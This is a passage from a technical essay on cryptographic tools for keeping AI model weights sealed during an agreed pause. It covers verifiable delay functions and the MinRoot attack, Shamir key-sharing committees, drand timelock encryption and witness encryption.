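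Cheating is hard because a prover that multiplies the correct y by some wrong factor w must also multiply the honest proof by an Lth root of w, a number that gives w when raised to the power L. The prover has to choose w before it learns L, and cryptographers believe nobody can find such roots without knowing φ(n) or something equivalent.

Anyone who knows φ(n) can find these roots easily. In the example, φ(n) is 220, and a short calculation gives 118 as a seventh root of 2. A cheating prover doubles the answer to 142 and multiplies the proof by 118, which gives 116 mod 253. The check passes because 116^7 × 2^2 mod 253 is 142. A party with the trapdoor can therefore not only skip the steps but also prove false results.

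Any odd power of −1 is −1, so everyone knows an odd root of −1. A cheater without the trapdoor could therefore claim 253 − 71 = 182 as the result and send 253 − 31 = 222 as the proof. To prevent this, Boneh and colleagues treat a number and its negative as the same result.

The prover must also fix y before learning L, because otherwise it could pick any π and calculate a y to fit. If the two sides cannot exchange messages live, the prover gets L by hashing the input together with the claimed y. Boneh and colleagues show that L should then be about 256 bits long, because with 128-bit primes a dishonest prover can prepare for a large set of primes and try false answers until one hashes to a prime in that set. This attack takes about 2^64 operations, which a government could carry out.

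Krzysztof Pietrzak devised a different proof for the same squarings. The prover reveals the number it had reached halfway, which splits the claim into two claims about T/2 squarings each. The verifier sends a random number that merges the two claims into one, and the prover and verifier repeat this until a single squaring is left. For a three-year computation at 2 nanoseconds per squaring, the proof would contain 56 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes with a 2,048-bit n, compared with 256 bytes for Wesolowski's. But making it would take about a second of extra squaring time, while Wesolowski's proof would take about 11 days with 100 processors. Pietrzak's proof may also be safer, since Boneh and colleagues show that it is secure whenever Wesolowski's is, and nobody has shown the reverse.

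### Getting rid of the trapdoor

Whoever multiplies p by q to produce n knows the trapdoor. One solution is for many parties to generate n together. Each contributes secret random numbers, and a protocol combines them into a product of two primes without anyone seeing the primes. *Scaling Distributed RSA Modulus Generation with a Dishonest Majority* (Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) presents such a protocol, Diogenes, which supports thousands of parties and stays secure however many of them cheat. A cheater can still halt the protocol, but the others find out who did it. In a test with 1,000 parties, Diogenes produced a 2,048-bit n in under 25 minutes.

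This would suit A and B in principle. If A takes part and erases its secret numbers, it doesn't need to trust B or anyone else to do the same. An outsider, however, has to trust that at least one participant was honest. Everyone also has to trust the software, which has a poor record. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, planned to use Diogenes with up to 1,024 participants, all of whom would have had to collude to recover the secret. During an audit, the security company ZenGo found a flaw that, CoinDesk reported, let anyone who saw a transcript of the protocol recover it.

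The parties could avoid secrets altogether by choosing an n so large that nobody can factor it. Boneh and colleagues dismiss this as impractical, because arithmetic on such large numbers gives attackers too many ways to split each squaring across processors.

Class groups are a better alternative. A class group is a finite set of mathematical objects that can be multiplied together, much like remainders mod n, and a single large prime defines the group. Anyone who knows the prime can do the squarings, but no one knows an efficient way to find the group's size, which would serve as the trapdoor. Wesolowski proposed class groups so that even the party running the setup learns no shortcut. A and B could derive the prime from a public random number, so they would need no ceremony.

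Class groups require the parties to trust less familiar mathematics. Wesolowski's and Pietrzak's proofs both fail if somebody can find a low-order element, which is an element that becomes 1 when raised to a small power. The standard heuristics suggest that about 44% of these groups have a size divisible by 3 and so contain an element of order 3. It is not known whether anyone can find such an element, and Boneh and colleagues say the question has received little study. Mathematicians can already write down a low-order element for some special primes, such as those of the form 2^k − 1, so neither side should be allowed to choose the prime.

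Quantum computers are also a concern for both kinds of setup. In *Papercraft*, Osadnik, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) note that quantum algorithms break every known practical VDF, and they built a possible replacement from lattices, a different branch of mathematics.

### How three days of analysis undid MinRoot

After the ZenGo audit, the Ethereum Foundation switched to a new VDF called MinRoot, which has no trapdoor because its modulus is a public prime p of about 256 bits. Each round takes the fifth root of a number mod p. The usual method needs about 254 squarings in a row, but checking a root only requires raising it to the fifth power. A separate short proof covers the whole chain, typically about a trillion rounds. The designers claimed that even 2^128 parallel processors could not double the speed. Supranational had already built a chip that did a round in 230 nanoseconds.

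In April 2023 the foundation invited leading cryptographers to spend three days attacking the design. Leurent, Mennink and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of MinRoot*, reported that computing a single root was not sequential after all. The attack works because the root of a product is the product of the roots. The attacker tabulates the roots of small primes in advance. To find the root of x, the attacker searches x, x + p, x + 2p and so on, which all have the same root mod p, for a number that is a product of small primes.

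For example, suppose p = 23 and the attacker has worked out that the fifth root of 2 is 6 and the fifth root of 3 is 18. It needs the fifth root of 13, which is not in the table. But 13 + 23 = 36 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 3, so the answer is 6 × 6 × 18 × 18, which is 3 mod 23. (As a check, 3^5 = 243 = 10 × 23 + 13.) At full size only about one candidate in 16 million is suitable, but many processors can test candidates at the same time.

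*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) gives the full analysis. With 2^29 processors, about 540 million, and a table of about a trillion entries, an attacker could compute each root 20 times as fast as the standard method. With 2^25 processors, the speedup would be 3.7-fold. These figures leave out the time the processors spend communicating, which might well cancel the speedup. Light travels about 70 metres in 230 nanoseconds, so the machine would have to fit in a fairly small building. At a watt per processor, the larger version would draw about 540 megawatts.

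The attack also applies to two older designs, Sloth++ and VeeDo, that rely on roots modulo a prime. VeeDo is the most exposed, because its prime has only 128 bits. Biryukov and colleagues think about 8,000 (2^13) processors might be enough to attack it in practice.

None of this gives a practical way to speed up repeated squaring with a 2,048-bit n. Biryukov and colleagues estimate that even with a prime of that length, their attacks would need at least 2^85 processors. Lior Rotem and Gil Segev proved that any method of speeding up repeated squaring would also factor n, provided the method only adds and multiplies numbers mod n without looking at how they are written. The MinRoot attack splits ordinary whole numbers into primes, so a theorem of this kind does not rule it out.

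MinRoot's history should worry anyone who plans to rely on a new delay function for years. Its designers had good credentials and a company had already built the hardware, but specialists broke the security claim in three days. In *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues, cryptographers at the Ethereum Foundation, explained that the designers had assumed they should test against the attacks used on hash functions and ciphers. Few people had studied how to gain a little speed by using huge numbers of processors, since hardly anyone had a reason to. The cryptographers recommended against using VDFs within Ethereum for the time being.

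### What hashing alone cannot do

Hash functions have had decades of scrutiny, so a VDF built only from hashing would be attractive. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan (2025), in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model*, proved that this is impossible in the random oracle model, a standard setting that replaces the hash function with an idealized one. The idealized function returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated, and users can learn about it only by querying it.

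Suppose Evaluate makes T queries to the box, one after another, and Verify makes only a small number, t. In each round, the attacker invents an imaginary box that matches every real answer seen so far and runs Evaluate on it. The attacker then sends all the queries from that run to the real box in parallel and uses the new answers in the next round. In the simplest case, where Verify never accepts a false output, a round that gives a wrong result must include at least one new query that Verify would make when checking the true output. Otherwise, some box would make Verify accept two different outputs. There are only t such queries, so at most t rounds can give a wrong result. After 2t + 1 rounds, the attacker takes the most common result, which is correct.

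Guan and colleagues extended the attack to the harder case of VDFs for which false proofs exist but nobody can feasibly find them. *Impossibility of VDFs in the ROM* (Abusalah, Azari and colleagues, 2025) extended it again to VDFs whose setup uses secret random numbers.

The theorem rules out a simple VDF whose security depends only on that of its hash function, but it does not break any VDF in use. It does not apply to Wesolowski's and Pietrzak's designs, which depend on repeated squaring as well as hashing. It also treats the hash function as a black box, so it does not cover designs that hash a number repeatedly and attach a succinct proof about the individual operations inside the hash function. Boneh and colleagues consider these designs plausibly secure even against quantum computers.

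If the output doesn't have to be unique, hashing is enough. Guan and colleagues note that proofs of sequential work exist in the random oracle model. These proofs show that somebody did a long chain of hashing, but they allow more than one valid result. A and B therefore need a full VDF only if they need a unique output.

### Waiting periods and inspections

A and B might agree that their models can't be unsealed until 90 days after a safety finding is published, so that others have time to object. When the finding appears, they hash it together with that day's public random number and start a VDF on the result. They don't need a unique output, so a hash-based proof of sequential work would also do.

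The timing is as unreliable as it is for time-lock puzzles. If the parties set T based on the speed of Cryptophage's FPGA, someone with a secret chip that takes 2 nanoseconds per squaring could produce evidence of a 90-day wait in less than three days.

For most purposes A and B could use a calendar, since each knows when the finding came out. A VDF would be more useful to a third country that suspected them of jointly backdating their records, because A and B could not produce months of sequential work in an afternoon. It could also help a machine without a reliable clock, including one that holds a key and releases it only after a delay.

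Verifiable delay functions are better suited to choosing sites for inspection. Suppose a pause covers 200 data centres in many countries, and inspectors visit five of them each month. Every country publishes a random number, and a program combines the numbers to pick the sites. Without a delay, the last country to publish could try thousands of numbers in private and publish one that keeps its own data centres off the list.

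To prevent this, the countries could have ten minutes to publish their numbers. The program would then hash the numbers together and feed the result into a VDF that takes ten hours on an FPGA. A country with a chip 35 times as fast would still need 17 minutes to learn what its number would do, and the window would have closed by then. If the organisers fear an even faster chip, they can easily lengthen the delay. Only one country has to choose its number honestly. The output must be unique, or whoever ran the computation could look for several valid results and publish the one that suited them best. The trapdoor must also be unknown to everyone, because anyone who had it could instantly work out the effect of each number.

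The owner of a fast chip would still learn the five sites more than nine hours before everyone else. This head start matters more for inspections than for lotteries, because it might be long enough to move equipment out of a building. The inspectors could prevent this by publishing the hash of a secret number beforehand, combining that number with the VDF's output to pick the sites, and revealing the number only when they arrive.

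Two rivals can use the secret number without a VDF. B publishes the hash of its secret, A then publishes its own number, and the two numbers together determine which of A's sites B will visit. Neither side can control the choice, and B can back out only by giving up its inspection. The VDF is worthwhile when many countries share an inspectorate that some of them distrust, because it stops an inspector from leaking the secret to a friendly country that publishes last.

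## Keys held by committees and public clocks

Whoever has the fastest chip can open a time-lock puzzle first, so its inventors preferred trusted agents when timing had to be precise. In the simplest version, A leaves its data key with one agent, perhaps a notary in a neutral country, who can release it on the chosen date. But the notary could sell the key, lose it or die, and a government could seize it.

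To reduce these risks, Rivest and colleagues suggested dividing the secret among several agents. How well this works depends on how many of them have to cooperate to open the seal.

### Splitting a key

Cutting the key into pieces is a poor way to divide it. If two keyholders each held half of a 256-bit key, either could make the key unrecoverable by losing their half. A thief who stole one half would have only 128 bits left to guess.

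Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and so on. Suppose A's data key is the number 11 and A wants any three of five keyholders to be able to recover it. A works with remainders after division by 17 and picks two random numbers, say 4 and 1, to make a parabola that has the value 11 at x = 0:

f(x) = 11 + 4x + x² mod 17

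Keyholder 1 gets f(1), keyholder 2 gets f(2), and so on. The five shares are 16, 6, 15, 9 and 5.

Any three keyholders can work out the value at x = 0. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and add the results to get 48 − 18 + 15 = 45, which is 11 mod 17. The multipliers depend only on which three keyholders take part.

Two keyholders together learn nothing about the key. Keyholders 1 and 2 can calculate that the key equals the third share plus 13 (mod 17), since 48 − 18 = 30 and 30 mod 17 is 13. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the key could be too. A faster computer does not help, because every possible key fits what they know equally well. Unlike a puzzle, the method therefore needs no assumption about which calculations are hard. For a real data key, A would replace 17 with a prime slightly larger than 2^256, and each share would be about as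 long as the key.

The keyholders can also replace their shares without changing the key. They add a second random parabola that is zero at x = 0, such as 3x + 5x². The first three shares become 7, 15 and 1, and the same multipliers still give 11. A thief who stole one share before the replacement and two after it cannot combine them to recover the key. But three old shares still reveal the key, so the replacement helps only if the keyholders erase the old ones. During a pause of several years, committee members will retire, and a group of them that kept enough old shares could still open the seal.

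A knows the key from the start because it chose the parabola. As with a puzzle, A has to erase what it knows, and B cannot check whether A has done so.

### Who can open and who can block

Suppose A and B set up a committee of seven keyholders, with three from A's bloc, three from B's and one neutral.

If any four keyholders can open a seal, either bloc can do so with the neutral keyholder's help. A needs only one keyholder from outside its own bloc to get its model back early, so the neutral is the obvious person to bribe, threaten or hack.

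Suppose blocs A and B have three keyholders each, and a seventh keyholder is neutral. If opening takes five keyholders, neither bloc can open the models with only the neutral's help. Bloc A would also need one keyholder to defect from B. Either bloc can keep the models sealed forever if all three of its keyholders refuse, because only four others remain.

The table gives the same analysis for other thresholds. Its last column is based on an assumed 5% chance that each keyholder, independently of the others, loses its share during the pause.

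| Keyholders needed, out of 7 | Who can open | Refusals that block | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Either bloc alone | 5 | 0.0006% |
| 4 | Either bloc with the neutral | 4 | 0.02% |
| 5 | Only with members of both blocs | 3 | 0.4% |
| 6 | Only with members of both blocs | 2 | 4.4% |
| 7 | Only everyone together | 1 | 30% |

With seven keyholders, the number needed to open a seal and the number needed to block its opening always add up to eight. B wants the first number to be high to prevent early opening, and A wants the second to be high to prevent a veto, but raising either number lowers the other. A larger committee has the same problem.

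Under a more elaborate rule, A could divide its data key into two parts that are useless separately, then give one part to each bloc as a 2-of-3 secret. Opening would take two keyholders from each bloc, so each bloc would still have a veto. A would have to win over two people on B's side instead of one, and neither bloc would depend on a neutral party. With a 5% chance of loss per keyholder, the key would be lost about 1.4% of the time.

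A veto would be less tempting if both models were sealed under the same committee key. Both would then open on the same day, so B could not keep A's model sealed without giving up its own. But this works only if both sides want their models back about equally. If B's model is much worse than A's, B may be happy to lose both.

Early opening is also hard to detect. Four keyholders could meet, combine their shares and give A the key without the other three noticing. Bonneau (2025) says in a backup slide to his talk *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* that attacks on networks that use split keys to produce random numbers are also invisible. Refusal, by contrast, is public, since everyone can see that the date has passed and the model is still sealed.

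### How cryptographers lost an election

In the table, a key that needs all seven shares is lost about 30% of the time, because the probability that all seven keyholders keep their shares is 0.95^7, or about 70%. A 5-of-7 key is lost only if at least three shares go missing.

Assuming that shares fail independently is optimistic, though. Suppose each bloc keeps its three shares in one government vault, and each vault has a 5% chance of being destroyed or captured. A 5-of-7 key then fails if either vault is lost, and the chance of that is almost 10%. A bloc should therefore spread its shares among different buildings and institutions, though a war or a change of government could still affect all of them.

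In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, lost the key needed to decrypt the votes in its own election. Its members voted online for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November, according to Daily Friend's *Human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025). The voting system, Helios, encrypted the votes, and three trustees each held part of the key. The society required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to fix the result or read individual votes.

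One trustee, Moti Yung, then lost his part of the key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. In its announcement, reproduced in the Cryptography mailing list's *When your security is too secure*, the society blamed an honest mistake and explained that nobody could obtain or verify the result. It had to annul the election and hold another. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that Yung resigned as trustee and the society will require only two of the three parts in future.

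If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, this change cuts the risk to the election from about 14% to 0.7%, but two trustees can now collude to read the votes. The society had to choose between the same two dangers that A and B face, and it changed its choice only after a failure.

A pause would be a harder test. The trustees were experts and had to look after their keys for little more than a month. The society could also ask its members to vote again, whereas A would have to retrain its model from scratch.

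### Agents that only keep time

A committee that knows whose key it holds can decide, when the date comes, that A does not deserve its model. Rivest and colleagues designed a scheme in which the agents have much less discretion. They act as public clocks and do not store anything for their users:

1. Each agent publishes a new secret value at regular times, perhaps every hour, and signs it. Nobody else knows the values in advance.
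2. A splits its data key into shares, say any three of five, and chooses five agents.
3. A sends one share to each agent and asks the agent to encrypt it under the value for a particular future hour. The agent returns the result and can forget the request.
4. A stores the five encrypted shares with its weights. When the hour arrives and at least three of the agents publish their values, anyone can recover the key.

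The agents do not have to know one another or work together. Each calculates its values backwards, applying a one-way function to the value for one hour to get the value for the hour before. Anyone with one value can therefore calculate all earlier ones, so an agent that is offline when its value is needed can publish any later value instead. But a thief who gets an agent's value for 2040 also gets every value before it.

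In a second version of the scheme, each agent publishes a public key for every future date and releases the matching private key on that date. A can then encrypt the shares without showing them to the agents. Rivest and colleagues calculated that one key a day for fifty years would take about 3.6 megabytes, and they thought the agents were simple enough to build into small tamper-proof devices.

They also pointed out that an observer cannot check what A has sealed before the release time. Even if A could prove that it had shared the key correctly, the message encrypted with that key might be junk.

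### Encrypting to a future signature

The service closest to these public clocks is drand. The League of Entropy, a consortium of companies, universities and foundations, has run it since 2019, mainly to supply lotteries and blockchains with random numbers that nobody can rig. On a chain called quicknet, the members jointly sign the current round number every three seconds, and the signature serves as the random number.

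*tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) turns these signatures into decryption keys. It uses Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin's identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as an email address, can serve as a public key, and a central authority gives each person the matching private key. In *tlock*, the public key is the number of a future round, and the private key is the signature the League will publish when that round arrives.

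To seal its model for three years, A would count about 31.6 million rounds ahead. The mathematics uses points on an elliptic curve, which anyone can add or multiply by a whole number. Calculating sG from a number s and a point G is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from G and sG. The League's secret is a number s, and its public key is P = sG. Hashing the round number gives another point, H, and the signature for that round is sH.

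The members created s together, each contributing random numbers, so each holds only a Shamir share and none knows s. To sign, each member multiplies H by its own share, and anyone can combine enough of these partial signatures with the usual multipliers. With the toy shares from earlier, 3 × 16H − 3 × 6H + 15H = 45H, which equals 11H on a curve whose points repeat after 17 steps. This is the signature for the secret 11, computed without anyone reconstructing the secret.

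The last ingredient is a pairing, a function e that takes two points and has the property that e(aX, bY) = e(X, Y)^(ab). In simplified form, A does the following:

1. It picks a random number r and stores rG with the encrypted weights.
2. It calculates e(P, H)^r from the public key and the future round number.
3. It hashes the result, uses the hash to mask the data key, and erases r and the data key.

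When the round arrives, the League publishes sH, and anyone can calculate e(rG, sH). This gives the same number that A used, because

e(P, H)^r = e(sG, H)^r = e(G, H)^(rs) = e(rG, sH).

For example, if r is 3 and s is 5, both sides of the calculation give e(G, H)^15. Before the date, A could recover the number only if it had kept r, which is a trapdoor like the prime factors in a puzzle.

On a desktop computer, the faster of two programs that Gailly and colleagues tested took about two milliseconds to lock a key and about one millisecond to unlock it. The League does no extra work, because its signature for a round opens every message locked to that round. It also doesn't know who has encrypted what. Gailly and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Michael Rabin and Christopher Thorpe for a similar service, but they knew of nobody who had put it into operation.

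The network could also sign a statement other than a round number, so the same method could release a key when a committee certifies a finding.

### Can enough members collude?

Even if the mathematics is sound, the scheme works only if fewer League members than the threshold are willing to sign early, and enough members to meet the threshold are still operating under the same key on the release date.

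The most recent dated count is from March 2025, when Bonneau reported 20 nodes (servers), of which 11 had to sign. Membership has changed since. That July, for example, Randamu (2025), the company that maintains the software, announced that the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya had joined. The project's home page (drand) now describes a coalition of 15 independent organisations but gives no signing threshold.

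Some organisations run more than one node, so fewer than 11 organisations may need to collude. In 2023, according to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, 18 organisations ran 22 nodes. The threshold then was 12, and with four more nodes than organisations, as few as eight organisations could have reached it. If 15 organisations run 20 nodes today, the minimum is six.

Eleven colluding nodes could open A's model in the first week of the pause, along with everything else that anyone had locked to the network. drand (2023) acknowledges that anyone who holds enough shares at any one time can calculate the League's secret, and with it every future signature. drand's *Security Model* recommends that members replace their shares often, so that a hacker has to break into enough nodes between one replacement and the next. But replacing shares leaves the secret unchanged, so it doesn't help once somebody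 has recovered the secret. It also doesn't protect against former members who kept compatible old shares.

Bonneau recommends changing the secret periodically, because a network like drand cannot otherwise recover from a compromise. That is sensible for lotteries, which need only the next random number, but weights locked under the old public key would become impossible to open, because opening them requires a signature made with the old secret.

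The members joined to provide random numbers, not to guard very valuable software. Gailly and colleagues report that the nodes are on several continents and that no cloud company hosts more than 30% of them. This protects against an accident or a single court order. It offers less protection if A's government wants to open A's model and is willing to pressure the operators of eleven nodes, who are listed on a public website, or hack their computers.

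*drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw that a single dishonest operator might have been able to exploit for eight months. In a version of the software released in June 2024, nodes accepted certain administrative commands from one another that they should have accepted only from their own operators. One operator could have ordered the other nodes to approve a new group, removed members round by round, and lowered the threshold until its own nodes held the whole secret.

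A member discovered the flaw on 18 February 2025, and Randamu issued a corrected version the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on a major network, because everyone would have noticed the other members being removed. Specialists had audited the changes to the cryptography, but the mistake was elsewhere in the 70,000-line revision. McClurg adds that the project had failed to raise money for a bug bounty and was looking for help to pay for more audits.

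### Will the clock still be running?

With 20 nodes and a threshold of 11, the clock stops if 10 nodes go offline. A short stoppage would only delay the opening. Gailly and colleagues report that the main network ran without interruption for about two and a half years, from August 2020 until they wrote their paper.

However, an attacker could use a partial stoppage to get its key before others do. The documentation on drand's security describes an attacker who runs one node and disables almost half of the others. Suppose B has a node and disables nine more on the day the models are due to open. Eleven remain, including B's. The other ten send B their partial signatures, and B adds its own but doesn't share it. B now has the key to its model, while A has to wait until the attack ends. After three years, a delay of a few weeks might matter, though a few hours hardly would.

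It is less certain that the network will still exist in several years. Protocol Labs, which had looked after drand for four years, turned its drand team into a separate company, Randamu, according to drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*. Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* says that a Swiss body in Zug now oversees the League. Members run their nodes for free. In August, Filecoin (2026), whose data-storage network depends on drand, announced a grant of $31,000 until the end of the year for distributing the random numbers and replacing shares every quarter. A and B could easily afford to pay more, but the members might then wonder whether they were running the network for A and B.

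The League has already closed one chain that people could use for timelock encryption. It launched the chain, called fastnet, in March 2023 to make such encryption available on its main network. Within a few months, a user found that fastnet's signatures did not quite follow a new technical standard. The mismatch made fastnet awkward to use with other software but was not a security flaw. Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, explains that running fastnet alongside a corrected replacement would have increased the load on the nodes by 90%. The League's members voted to close fastnet in stages and replace it with quicknet.

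The League planned to stop fastnet in December 2023, after which its members would delete their shares. Romailler warned that nobody would then be able to decrypt messages locked to later dates. The League could not contact the affected users individually because it does not know who uses its signatures. It could only ask them to encrypt their messages again under the new chain, and someone who has sealed a file properly and erased the key cannot do that.

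The closure took longer than planned, and drand eventually gave users until 31 October 2024 to move. If A had sealed a model to fastnet for three years in April 2023, it would have needed a signature in April 2026, about a year and a half after that deadline. Assuming the members deleted their shares as planned, no one could open the sealed model. If enough of them kept compatible shares, they could open it at any time, even before April 2026. The closure also weakened the seal before fastnet shut down, because the League first cut the network from 21 nodes to 14 and its threshold from 11 to 8.

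A network that is closing can publish its secret, which opens every pending message at once, or delete it, which leaves them all sealed forever. It can also transfer the secret to a new group of members. The software allows this even if the two groups have no members in common, and the public key stays the same. A treaty that relied on a clock network would need a commitment to make this transfer, with successors agreed in advance. According to the official documentation, however, the League's members will delete their keys if it shuts down.

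### Committee, clock or puzzle

*Timelock Encryption* (Melissaris and Romailler, 2025) divides timelock encryption into puzzle-based and authority-based methods. Drand and a committee are both authority-based, but they behave differently when used for a three-year seal.

| | Time-lock puzzle | drand | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | When somebody finishes the squarings, which depends on their chip | Within seconds of the date | When enough keyholders agree |
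| Work for A | A machine running for the whole pause | A few milliseconds | Choosing and paying keyholders |
| Has to survive | A few hundred bytes and a computer | The network, under the same public key | Enough shares |
| To extend the pause | Impossible if A has a copy | Impossible without stopping the round for everyone | Keyholders do nothing |
| A thief who copied the file | Can open it by solving the puzzle | Can open it on the date | Also needs the key from the committee |

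drand controls release time far better than a puzzle and takes far less computation. Gailly and colleagues cite the early solution of LCS35 as evidence that puzzles are too sensitive to new hardware. But LCS35 needed no maintenance for twenty years, and a stranger with a home computer could still open it. By contrast, a message locked to drand's fastnet network became unreadable if its release date was more than about twenty months after the network's launch.

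Drand gives less protection against theft than a puzzle does. Its signature is public, so a thief with a copy of A's encrypted file can read it as soon as A can, without three years of computing. A can again prevent this by first encrypting the data key with its own public key. This matters less with a committee, because the keyholders can give the key to A in private, but they also have to be sure that the person asking for it really represents A.

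A and B could combine the methods. If A locks its data key to the committee and then locks the result to a drand round, nobody can open the model before the date unless both the committee and the League collude. After the date, the committee can still extend the pause by waiting. However, the model is lost if either lock becomes impossible to open, and a bloc with a veto can still block the opening.

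To guard against the loss of a clock, A could divide the key among three separate networks so that any two could release it, much as Rivest and colleagues let users choose their own agents. This would need two more networks as dependable as drand, run by different people on different software. A puzzle would be a cheaper backup, but someone with faster hardware could solve it early. If A added a ten-year puzzle in case drand disappeared, and based its length on the speed of the FPGA that solved LCS35, someone with a 2-nanosecond chip could open the model in about three and a half months.

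## Releasing a key when a condition is met

The agreement between A and B lets both sides open their models early if evaluators reach an agreed safety finding. A public clock is no use for this, and a committee could ignore the finding or approve a false one. Ideally, the finding itself would unlock the data key, so nobody could block or rush the release. An existing cryptographic tool can do this for some findings, but probably not for the kind that A and B care about most.

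### Encrypting to a statement

In *Witness Encryption and its Applications* (2013), Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed encrypting a message to a mathematical statement instead of a key. To decrypt the message, a reader needs a witness, which is data showing that the statement is true. For example, someone could encrypt a message so that reading it requires the solution to a particular crossword or a short proof of the Goldbach conjecture. The only requirement is that a computer can quickly check a proposed witness. The person who encrypts the message does not need to know a witness, or even whether one exists, and does not need to take part in decryption.

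A could lock its data key to the statement "this theorem has a proof of under a million lines", with the proof written in a language that a computer can check. The length limit keeps the checking manageable. *Non trivial witness encryption and Null iO from standard assumptions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a bitcoin reward is locked to a length-limited proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved.

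The 2013 scheme uses a puzzle in which the solver has a list of sets and must choose some of them so that every number appears exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, and the sets are {1, 2}, {3} and {2, 3}. The encryptor gives the numbers secret values, say 2, 3 and 5, and multiplies the values in each set to get 6, 5 and 15. It publishes these products in a disguised form that people can multiply but not read or divide. The key is the disguised form of 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Someone who knows that {1, 2} and {3} solve the puzzle can multiply the disguised 6 by the disguised 5 to get the key. Choosing {1, 2} and {2, 3} gives the disguised form of 90 instead, because the number 2 is counted twice. Any statement with a checkable witness can be converted into a puzzle of this kind, usually a very large one.

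The security guarantee is that nobody can learn anything about the message if the statement is false. If the statement is true, anyone with a witness can decrypt the message. Garg and colleagues deliberately made no guarantee for the case in which the statement is true but nobody has found a witness yet. This would be a seal's situation throughout the pause, since the theorem may well have a proof that nobody knows.

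A seal therefore needs a stronger version, extractable witness encryption, which Shafi Goldwasser and others proposed later in 2013. It guarantees that anyone who can learn something about the message could also produce a witness. More precisely, a procedure can extract a witness from a successful attacker's behavior.

### The price of a lock

The disguise in the 2013 scheme depended on multilinear maps, and attackers broke several proposed versions of these. Another approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, the program-scrambling technique mentioned in the section on delay functions. It rests on well-studied assumptions but is far too slow to use. Slides from a 2025 talk hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, still describe a practical general-purpose scheme as future work.

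Three proposals from 2026 show how quickly this has changed. The sizes below are for locking one key so that breaking the lock should take about 2^100 operations. *Praxis* (Tse, Vanjani and Vesely, 2026) gives all three sizes and proposes the scheme with the smallest.

| Scheme | Size of the locked key | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Soukhanov and colleagues | about 372 terabytes | Heuristic security; an attack works on some programs |
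| Hair and Sahai | over 118 million terabytes | Proved secure in an idealised model |
| Tse and colleagues | 8.5 gigabytes | Proved secure under more assumptions, including an honest setup |

*Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs* (Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a witness encryption scheme designed to work efficiently with modern proof systems. Some of the same researchers then found an attack on the scheme. Lev Soukhanov has proposed a patch, but neither the original scheme nor the patched version has a proof of security.

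*Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups* (Hair and Sahai, September 2026) gave the first scheme proven secure without any unproved assumption beyond an idealised model. In that model, attackers can add and subtract the encoded numbers but cannot exploit how they are written. Hair and Sahai had spent several months on the problem without success. An AI model, ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra, found the main results after they suggested a general strategy.

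Tse and colleagues cut the size of the lock by more than ten orders of magnitude within about two months, using Claude and GPT to work out many of the details. Encryption takes seconds on a laptop, and so does decryption with a suitable proof. The lock would add less than half a percent to the size of a two-terabyte model.

Both schemes turn the statement into equations whose unknowns are all 0 or 1, and then into conditions on a table of the products of every pair of unknowns. If the table comes from an actual solution, it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

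Tse and colleagues give a small example of how someone might cheat. Suppose the equations are xz = 1 and y(x + z) = 1. They have no solution, because the first makes x and z both 1, and the second then requires 2y = 1. But a cheat can average the tables for y = 0 and y = 1. The left side of the second equation is 0 in one table and 2 in the other, so it averages to the required 1, and the averaged table passes every test even though it has rank two.

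The ciphertext hides the key behind secret integers, and the rank of a table determines how many of them its owner must find. With a real witness there is only one, which the computer finds after trying about 700 million candidates. With Praxis, someone without a real witness must guess four at once, unless they can solve a hard lattice problem. The best known attack of this kind takes about 2^101 operations, or 80,000 years at 10^18 operations per second.

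Tse and colleagues keep the lock the same size for every statement by encrypting to Groth16, a proof system that compresses the evidence that a program accepted some input into a short proof. A could write its end terms as an ordinary computer program, and anyone with an input that the program accepts could make the proof and decrypt. But setting up Groth16 requires secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps them can make valid proofs of false statements and so open every seal that uses the setup. As with the prime factors behind a time-lock puzzle, A and B would have to run the setup jointly or trust whoever did.

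Praxis is also secure only if an elliptic curve, a hash function and the lattice problem are all as strong as cryptographers think. Computer-checked proofs cover its correctness and its central security theorem, but they assume those idealised models. Similar schemes have failed before. Tse and colleagues point to one that has a published security proof, even though anyone can calculate its key from the statement and the ciphertext.

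*Cassiopeia*, by Saereesitthipitak and Zindros, avoids the difficult mathematics by having a committee hold the secret and release it after somebody posts a solution on a blockchain. This is much easier to build, but the committee can release the secret without a solution.

### A blockchain as the clock

Witness encryption can also lock a key to a date, with no committee and no machine working on a puzzle. Cryptographers worked out how to do this with Bitcoin by the end of 2014 and published the full method in 2018. Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing the hash of the one before. To add a block, computers called miners compute enormous numbers of hashes until one falls below a target. The system adjusts the target so that a miner succeeds about every ten minutes.

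To seal its model for three years, A would encrypt the data key to the statement "some valid chain extends today's chain by 157,788 blocks". Once the public chain is that long, anyone can use it as the witness. Only the block headers are needed, which total 12.6 megabytes at 80 bytes each.

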